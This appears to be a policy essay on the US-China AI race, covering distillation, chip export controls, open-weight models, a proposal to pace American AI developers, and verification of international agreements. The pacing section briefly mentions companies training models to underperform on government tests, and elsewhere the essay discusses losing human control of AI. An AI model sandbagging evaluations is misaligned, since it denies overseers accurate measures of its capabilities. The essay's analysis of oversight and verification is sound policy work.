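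Epoch tentatively guesses that distillation reduces the computing power a follower needs several-fold, but less than tenfold. Heffernan reports a more precise estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, which calculated that the United States had about 16 times as much computing power for training as China. Without distillation, that would have put the United States 13 months ahead. The institute estimated that distillation closed roughly half of that gap, leaving the lead of about six and a half months that tests show. This estimate depends on a model of how computing power turns into capability, and other kinds of copying might account for some of the difference. War on the Rocks, a national security publication, warns that isolating distillation's contribution would be complex.

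The dispute over Kimi K3 shows how hard it is to prove distillation in a particular case. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that K3's test results fit the charge. K3 was much weaker at hacking than at other tasks. Anthropic blocks advanced requests for help with hacking, so a model trained on Claude's answers would learn general skills but little about hacking. This pattern is suggestive, but a company that had never used Claude could produce it by doing little to train its model in hacking. China's embassy called the accusations entirely unfounded.

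The political argument is about how to describe the practice. The House committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms help supply the data on which Chinese models train. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) replies that distillation is a widely accepted technique. Both claims can be true. OpenAI, for example, distils its own large models into smaller ones without breaking anyone's terms of service.

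Stealing a model's parameters would shorten a Chinese developer's lag far more than distillation, to almost nothing, because the developer would have the model itself. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* says that American companies are far from able to keep out a determined state. If so, a Chinese developer could have a dangerous model shortly after an American company completes it.

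### What a halt would take away

The Institute for Progress's figures allow an estimate of *s*, the extra time a follower needs when it has less to copy. Suppose American companies stop training at the start of January but keep selling their existing models. Chinese developers are six and a half months behind, so they keep copying and catch up in mid-July. After that they have no better model to copy and depend on Chinese computing power alone, so a capability that American companies would have reached in February arrives 13 months late, in March of the following year.

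In the formula, *g* and *s* are each six and a half months. The full delay occurs only if the halt lasts long enough. For anything American models could already do in January, *s* is zero, because Chinese developers can still copy it.

Thirteen months is probably somewhat high, because Chinese developers keep what they have already copied and can use it in research. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, makes this point about each generation of American models, and notes that MiniMax claims its M2.7 model helped with its own training. Better models may also become more useful as research assistants. Still, AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted.

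To curb distillation, the White House has issued a memo, Congress is considering bills, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have agreed to coordinate, according to Fudan University. By the same arithmetic, if these efforts stopped distillation completely, the American lead would grow to 13 months. But a later halt would then take nothing more away from Chinese developers, so *s* would be zero and the longest possible world delay would still be 13 months.

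A crackdown on distillation would matter more to a government that wanted to stay ahead throughout a pause. The United States would keep its lead for six and a half months with distillation and 13 months without it. People in Washington told Qian that a larger lead would make them more comfortable with slowing down, but nobody could say how large it had to be.

### Chips

The United States can put pressure on Chinese developers too, because they depend on chips designed by American companies. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and to the equipment for making them. These export controls limit how much computing power DeepSeek can get, even though an American court may be unable to stop it from training.

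Chan, who researches China's AI industry, told a House committee in April that Chinese developers, particularly start-ups, were short of computing power because of the controls and a lack of capital. Anthropic also considers computing power China's main limit. It argued in May that the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing loopholes in the controls and stopping distillation. Anthropic would benefit commercially if its Chinese competitors fell behind, but the lower end of its range is close to what the Institute for Progress's figures imply.

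The loopholes include smuggling chips and renting computing power abroad. Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the controls cover, and Heffernan mentions claims that the company used restricted chips in Thailand. The embassy's denial also covered these claims. Renting is harder to control than buying because the chips never have to enter China. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that the United States had tightened its rules on rented computing power in Asia. It said that these controls, immature Chinese chips and the distillation crackdown could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

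A rough calculation suggests that the controls have set Chinese developers back three to four months. If a 16-fold gap in computing power produces a 13-month lag, and each doubling of the gap adds the same amount, then each doubling adds a little over three months. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the largest American technology companies would spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, against $102 billion for the largest Chinese ones. Given that 7.5-fold gap in spending, Chinese companies would probably have trailed even if they could buy any chip. If the controls explain the rest of the 16-fold gap in computing power, they account for about one doubling.

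The true cost could be much higher. Chinese companies may spend less because they can't buy the best chips, and one year's spending is a poor measure of the computing power a country has accumulated.

Some of Trump's advisers doubt that the controls will keep working. David Sacks has argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to make its own. Epoch thinks China's chip production will take years to catch up, and doesn't expect the gap in capabilities to narrow much over the next two or three years, but is much less certain about the period after that. DeepSeek has already begun switching to chips made by the Chinese company Huawei, according to Ahmed. The controls may therefore lengthen the American lead now and leave the United States with less influence over Chinese developers later.

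### Restraints inside China

Money is the most obvious restraint on Chinese developers. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours, partly because it is hard to charge for models that anyone can download. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion by the time of Transformer's comparison, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. The House committee says state capital supports Chinese open-weight models, so the Chinese government could relax this restraint.

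China's rules do less to limit training, because its 2023 rules on generative AI don't cover models that a company keeps for research. No single Chinese company sets the pace, so restraint by one would delay the Chinese frontier very little. Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when CAISI (2025) tested it in November 2025, but by the following April a DeepSeek model had taken its place.

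Officials in Beijing also seem less excited about AGI than their American counterparts. The country's main planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. Some prominent scientists, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, think AGI would need a body, which makes them less inclined to focus entirely on training larger language models. But these attitudes could change if American developers stopped and China had a chance to take the lead.

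A change of policy could matter a great deal because China's computing power is scattered. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, written before 2026, estimated that OpenAI had 5 to 10 percent of the world's advanced computing power, DeepSeek barely 1 percent, and China as a whole about 15 percent. If Beijing pooled two-thirds of China's share in one project, that project would have 10 percent of the world's total, equal to the highest estimate for OpenAI. This could speed up Chinese progress by months (*a* in the formula) and cancel part of the delay from having less to copy.

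China might instead respond to a halt by becoming more cautious too, and the two governments have started talking about AI safety. In May, according to Axios, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they would set up a protocol on AI safety, but that this was possible only because the United States was ahead. In September, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a regular dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for discussing incidents. Neither commits China to slow down. If Bessent is right about why China is willing to talk, a long American halt would weaken the American position in any negotiation.

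### Models that nobody can withdraw

Most leading Chinese developers publish the parameters of their best models, so later pressure can't withdraw those models from use. A court or government can order a company to shut down a closed model, because people use it through the company's own computers, but no such order can recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. AISI notes that users can remove the safeguards, share copies and run them where nobody is watching. Chinese pressure on Chinese developers has the same limit.

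These models can already do damage. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack on a company's network in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't block the attempts.

An open-weight model doesn't advance the frontier just by being available, but if every leading developer stopped tomorrow, anyone with enough computing power could continue training from the best published one, including developers that no government had thought to restrict. A halt after the release of a dangerous model could prevent a worse one, but people would still have the released model. Some developers may become more cautious about releases, and Epoch reported in April that Alibaba was moving towards closed models. Closing them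 would keep future models within reach of Chinese regulators, though not of American ones.

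## A proposal to slow American developers without China's agreement

If Chinese developers depend on copying American models, the United States could slow AI down for a while without waiting for China to agree. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, published a plan for doing so. It wrote the plan in about a week, after employees of the leading AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. Both the letter and the group's own earlier plan had called for an international effort, but the group thought it might be better to start with a domestic rule, which wouldn't need a second government's agreement.

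A federal rule would bind every American developer at once, so a company that obeyed it would not lose its place to an American rival within weeks, as it might if it paused alone. The main question is how long American developers could slow down before a Chinese company took the lead.

### The four options

The simplest option is a temporary halt to improving frontier models, including models that a company keeps for its own use. The government could require companies to use all their computing power to run existing models for outside customers, leaving none for training. Auditors would check how the companies used their chips. A company could still prepare for the restart by stockpiling training data, and its engineers could keep finding cheaper ways to run models. The group sees the halt as a stopgap until better rules are ready.

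A longer-lasting option is to require each developer to reserve minimum shares of its computing power, perhaps 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research that it publishes. A developer with 100,000 chips would have 5,000 left to make its models more capable. The group assumes that the safety research would incidentally improve capabilities about as much as another 5,000 chips would.

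Requiring companies to publish their safety research makes the safety share easier to enforce. Safety research overlaps so much with other AI research that an inspector often couldn't tell them apart. But a company that has to publish its code and results gains little by passing off other research as safety research, because it pays for work that also benefits its competitors. The company might still keep its best methods out of the published research, which would make that research less useful. The group would therefore start with a share of about 5 percent, let auditors approve some redactions, and raise the share once the system worked.

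A company could cheat on the customer share too. It might sell computing power to a friendly firm, which would use it to generate practice problems and graded answers and sell these back as training data. The group would ban companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on their customers' conversations. Auditors inside each company, with the same access as a trusted employee, would look for violations. The government would also test the companies' models and tighten the shares if progress was too fast. A company might train a model to do badly on these tests, but the group thinks auditors could expose this by giving the model extra training on the test tasks.

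Instead of setting shares, the government could bar companies from using a model to help with AI research until at least nine months after it finished training. Anthropic's voluntary wait is 14 days. The rule would have the largest effect if AI greatly accelerated its own development, because each generation of models would have to wait before helping to build the next. People who doubt that AI will do this have less reason to object, since they should expect the rule to be a small burden.

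Auditors would have to decide whether a model's work counted as AI research and when its training had finished. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's post thought the second decision would be difficult. A company might wait nine months, give an old model much more training, and claim it was still the old model. The same reader worried that more capable models would build up while developers learned little about how they behaved in real use.

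The group's ideal rule would limit risk directly. Several independent assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work in the coming months would lead to catastrophe. The government would average their estimates and require the company to keep that average below a set level, such as 1 percent a month.

That figure comes from a rough example. The group supposes that, at full speed, AI would take 18 months to go from automating all coding to outperforming top experts at nearly all mental work, and that there would be a 75 percent chance of humans permanently losing control. It thinks the ceiling could reduce that chance to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. Three companies that each ran a 1 percent risk every month would reach a combined risk of 40 percent in about 17 months. If the slowdown stretched the transition to 30 months, the ceiling would have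 to be nearer 0.6 percent. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

A company could meet the ceiling on estimated extinction risk by using safer but less efficient methods, without necessarily slowing down. But the ceiling is the easiest option to abuse. Nobody can check an estimate of extinction risk against experience, so companies would press assessors for low estimates, and a government could use a high estimate to punish a company it disliked. An auditor verifying a share of computing power has much less room for judgment.

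### Legal authority

The group believes the government could impose pacing today with very little preparation. One reader objected that no law allows it. The president's emergency economic powers look unpromising, because the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that they do not cover peacetime tariffs. The Defense Production Act lets the government direct industrial output, but Congress wrote it to increase production, not restrict it. The reader thought a new law and its detailed rules would take four to six years, until 2030 at the earliest. Members of the group expect AI to fully automate coding between 2027 and 2030.

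Congress can move much faster in an emergency. Another reader pointed to the laws it passed after the September 11 attacks and during the pandemic, some of them within days. A plain halt would also need fewer detailed rules than a risk ceiling. But such a law is unlikely during President Trump's term unless a disaster changes his mind.

The auditors would also need legal powers. METR has had employee-level access at Anthropic, but Anthropic can withdraw it, and would have the most reason to do so when an audit was about to restrict training. Bank examiners avoid this problem because the law gives them access whether or not the bank agrees.

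### How long China would need

The group estimates that the American lead is four to eight months, and that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies halted. The difference, also four to eight months, is the time Chinese developers would lose by having less to copy. In the formula, *g* and *s* therefore add up to 12 months, so with *a* at zero the world delay is min(*d*, 12). A ten-month halt would delay powerful AI by ten months, but a two-year halt would delay it by only one year.

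The one-year estimate is the group's judgment, and the group gives no calculation for it. It is close to the 13 months that follow from the Institute for Progress's estimates, but those are uncertain too. The table shows how the result changes under other assumptions, starting from a six-month lead.

| Assumption | *g* | *s* | *a* | Longest world delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group is right | 6 | 6 | 0 | 12 months |
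| Copying matters half as much | 6 | 3 | 0 | 9 months |
| Copying doesn't matter | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 months |
| China speeds up by 4 months | 6 | 6 | 4 | 8 months |
| Copying matters half as much and China speeds up by 4 months | 6 | 3 | 4 | 5 months |

China might speed up by pooling its chips in one project, or by recruiting researchers whose American employers had stopped.

Some analysts doubt that copying matters as much as the group thinks. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that researchers in China publish more than 40 percent of the world's AI papers, and that about half of all AI researchers grew up and studied there. This is fairly weak evidence, because the number of papers is a poor measure of who can train a frontier model, and many researchers from China work in the United States. The newsletter mtslive notes in *America First* that some people who fear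 China will overtake the United States also say China's progress depends on American models, which would make overtaking hard.

Under the group's first option, American companies would keep selling their existing models, so Chinese developers could continue copying them, perhaps more cheaply than now, until they caught up.

Rules that slow American companies without stopping them would use up their lead more gradually than a halt would. Suppose China is six months behind and keeps up its present pace, while American companies work at half speed. China catches up after a year, by which time the Americans have made six months of progress. After a complete halt, China would catch up in six months. The world loses six months of progress in both cases, because the total delay equals the lead, however quickly the government uses it up.

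### Reasons to act first

An American slowdown might persuade China to slow down too. The Chinese government also has reason to fear AI that nobody can control, and it may copy the American rules without signing anything. If China refused at first, the United States would still have auditors with experience and rules it had tested, ready for a later agreement. And if China came close to taking the lead, the American government could let its companies speed up again.

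Slowing down could even lengthen the American lead, because the companies can't yet stop a determined state from stealing their systems. Suppose an American company working at full speed builds a superhuman AI system in 12 months, and China steals it a month later. The lead is then one month. Suppose instead that the company takes 18 months and uses the extra time to secure its data centers, so that China has to build its own system, which takes 24 months. The lead is then six months. The numbers are invented, and the argument works only if the companies really do improve their security. OpenAI and Anthropic both used their 2026 pauses partly to do so.

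In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) also wrote that the United States might not need other countries' cooperation, at least in the short term. If strict chip controls and very strong security preserved its lead, it could control the frontier through domestic regulation. Both are researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction.

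### Spending the lead

If the United States slows down in 2027 and China catches up, the United States will have no lead left to use when AI becomes more dangerous. In his 2024 essay, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the United States should build a large lead and "cash in" part of it for safety work near the end of the race. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that this assumes the government will consider safety important when the time comes, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration.

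Whether the government should slow down now or save its lead depends largely on how likely it is to slow down later. Larsen and colleagues thought that a year of safety research near the end could be worth five ordinary years. If so, a government should save its lead only if it is more than 20 percent likely to use it later. If a late year is worth ten ordinary years, the threshold falls to 10 percent. The AI Futures Project warns that a government that plans to wait may change its mind, or may recognise the right moment only after it has passed.

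Some members of the group think strict pacing today would clearly be good, and others think it would be neutral or slightly good. They all favor strict pacing once AI can do all of a company's coding. Until then, they want the government to try out milder rules, such as a safety share of 5 to 20 percent.

Speeding up again could be difficult. The government would have to notice that China was about to take the lead, and Chinese developers might keep their best models secret. If it noticed two months late, and American companies then needed three months to train a better model, it would have to allow five months for the restart before China drew level, which would cut the possible delay from 12 months to seven. The companies would also be hurrying to build more dangerous systems than those they had stopped working on, so the restart could undo much of the safety benefit.

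OpenAI resumed its largest planned run within weeks, but its staff had stayed and rivals had not had time to get far ahead. The American reactor industry is a much more discouraging precedent because it lost its experienced workforce over 30 years, but a one-year halt would do far less damage. Companies that kept even 5 percent of their computing power for research would probably restart more easily than those that stopped completely.

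### Unused computing power

Companies could keep buying chips during a halt on training. Suppose a company plans a six-month training run on 50,000 chips, and the government imposes a one-year halt. By the time the halt ends, the company has 100,000 chips. If it can use them all efficiently, it finishes the run in three months and makes up three of the 12 months it lost. Capabilities would also rise unusually fast just after the halt, when people might be least prepared.

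The AI Futures Project calls this spare computing power "dry tinder". It considers the problem more serious for international agreements, because they could last for years while chips accumulate. Under a domestic rule, most of the chips would serve customers, but a company could move them back to training whenever the law allowed. The government could limit the jump in training by reducing the customer share in steps, for example from 100 percent to 90 and then to 80. It might not have time for this if it lifted the rules because China had nearly caught up.

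### A less careful leader

A slowdown could put a less careful developer in the lead. Rendall and colleagues call this problem the unilateralist's curse. If several developers can each build a dangerous system, the least cautious one decides whether anybody does. Anthropic considers Chinese government leadership in AI one of the greatest threats to a good outcome because authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and powerful AI could do that work instead.

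How much weight this deserves depends on how dangerous AI is when Americans lead. The AI Futures Project put the chance of losing control at 75 percent at full speed and 40 percent with pacing. With those figures, even on the pessimistic assumption that a Chinese lead would be just as bad as losing control, pacing would be worthwhile unless it had more than about a 58 percent chance of giving China the lead. On the same assumption, somebody who puts the danger at 10 percent at full speed and 5 percent with pacing should accept only about a 5 percent chance of a Chinese lead.

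Mark Zuckerberg warned that a policy that slowed American releases "even by a month" could endanger American leadership, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). His essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, published on August 10, argues that the greatest danger is one person, company or government controlling superintelligent AI. He writes that courts would become less fair if only one litigant had a superintelligent lawyer, but fairer if everyone had one. He expects the same of security software.

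A one-month delay would not erase a lead of four to eight months, although lawmakers could later make the law stricter. Axios reports that Zuckerberg thinks leads can be as short as weeks. That is true among American companies, but a rule that delayed them all equally would not change their order.

His wider argument deals better with people misusing AI than with AI that nobody can control. Giving everyone a superintelligent lawyer doesn't help if the lawyers pursue their own aims. He does want humanity to keep control, and he proposes that companies share unfinished models with the government so that it can find security flaws without slowing anyone down. Some kinds of pacing would suit his aim of spreading AI widely. A 70 percent customer share would give the public more computing power, and the nine-month rule would let the public use a new model before its developer could use it for AI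 research.

Zuckerberg delayed a Meta model but opposed a coordinated slowdown, arguing that companies already have strong commercial and legal reasons to make their systems safe (Business Times, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months*, 2026). The two positions are consistent, because a delay at Meta does not slow other American companies. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligent AI, answered Zuckerberg's essay by calling on governments to facilitate a pause (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026).

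### The case against racing

Rendall and colleagues argue that trying to win a race to superintelligent AI would be dangerous even for the country in front. It could still lose the race, and it could provoke a war, because a government that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage may be tempted to attack first. They think nuclear weapons make such an attack unlikely, though still conceivable in a crisis over Taiwan, which makes many of the world's advanced chips. Humans could also lose control of AI, and a race would make this more likely by taking time and money away from safety research.

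Like Ó hÉigeartaigh, they doubt that China is racing. The Chinese government has not imposed the kind of secrecy on AI that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and American officials have let Nvidia sell some powerful chips to China, which would be strange in an all-out race.

This is a good argument against speeding up. It gives less support to a unilateral halt, because a country can stop trying to increase its lead without giving the lead away. For a country acting alone, Rendall and colleagues recommend safety research. No government wants its rivals to lose control of AI, so each has a reason to share what it learns. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing safety methods would reduce the United States' lead only a little, but it helps only if researchers find working methods in time.

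### Verifying an agreement

The AI Futures Project expects domestic pacing to gain a year or so at most, while an international agreement could gain years or even decades. Barnett (2026) also argues in *The Closing Window* that lasting restraint requires an agreement, because a country that slows down alone risks falling behind, and rivals will keep to limits only if they can check on each other.

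Barnett, who also works at MIRI, describes an agreement that bans training runs using more than a set amount of computing power. Governments would gather their AI chips into data centers that other countries could monitor, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that makes powerful models cheaper to train. People could keep using existing models, except any that were catastrophically dangerous.

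He thinks such an agreement will become harder to enforce. As training methods improve, the computing power needed for a given capability falls each year by a factor of between three and sixty, according to various estimates. If a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, in two years it would take about 11,000 at the slowest of those rates and about 28 at the fastest. Inspectors could probably find 11,000 chips, but somebody could hide 28 in an ordinary building.

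Governments would also struggle to contain a dangerous model once someone had trained it. A model that takes 100,000 chips to train may need only a few to run. The parameters of the largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary hard drive, and no country can yet prove to another that it has deleted every copy. Barnett doubts that governments will recognise the point of no return before they pass it, so he wants them to start tracking chips and building monitoring tools now.

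A domestic slowdown would reduce American research on cheaper training, but Chinese research would continue and chips would keep spreading to other countries. The slowdown would be most useful if governments spent the extra year negotiating an agreement and preparing to verify it.

They could begin with inspections. Scher and Thiergart explain that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras in data centers immediately, if governments let them in. Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. One promising method is to give a group of perhaps 128 chips fast connections to each other but only a slow connection to the outside. The chips can still answer users' questions, because text contains little data, but they can't exchange enough data to join thousands of others in a large training run.

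Most of the other methods need years of research. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one kind of tamper-resistant monitoring device in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. If that work started only when American companies halted, China might catch up before the device was ready. Without such tools, countries might have to switch off most of their AI chips and let inspectors confirm it, which would deprive people of AI services they already use.

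The START treaties offer some encouragement, because the United States and the Soviet Union allowed intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites although neither trusted the other. But one of the plan's readers pointed out that the United States created its agency for such inspections only in 1988. By then the two countries had been negotiating for decades, everyone knew what nuclear weapons could do, and Mikhail Gorbachev led the Soviet Union.

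The Institute for Progress therefore wants the United States to use its new dialogue with China to prepare verification measures before anyone has agreed to slow down. Noahpinion's guest post about the same employees' letter, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, also favors preparation, although its authors are unsure how much automated research will speed up AI. They fear that without preparation, a public backlash could lead to badly designed measures, such as broad bans on new data centers.
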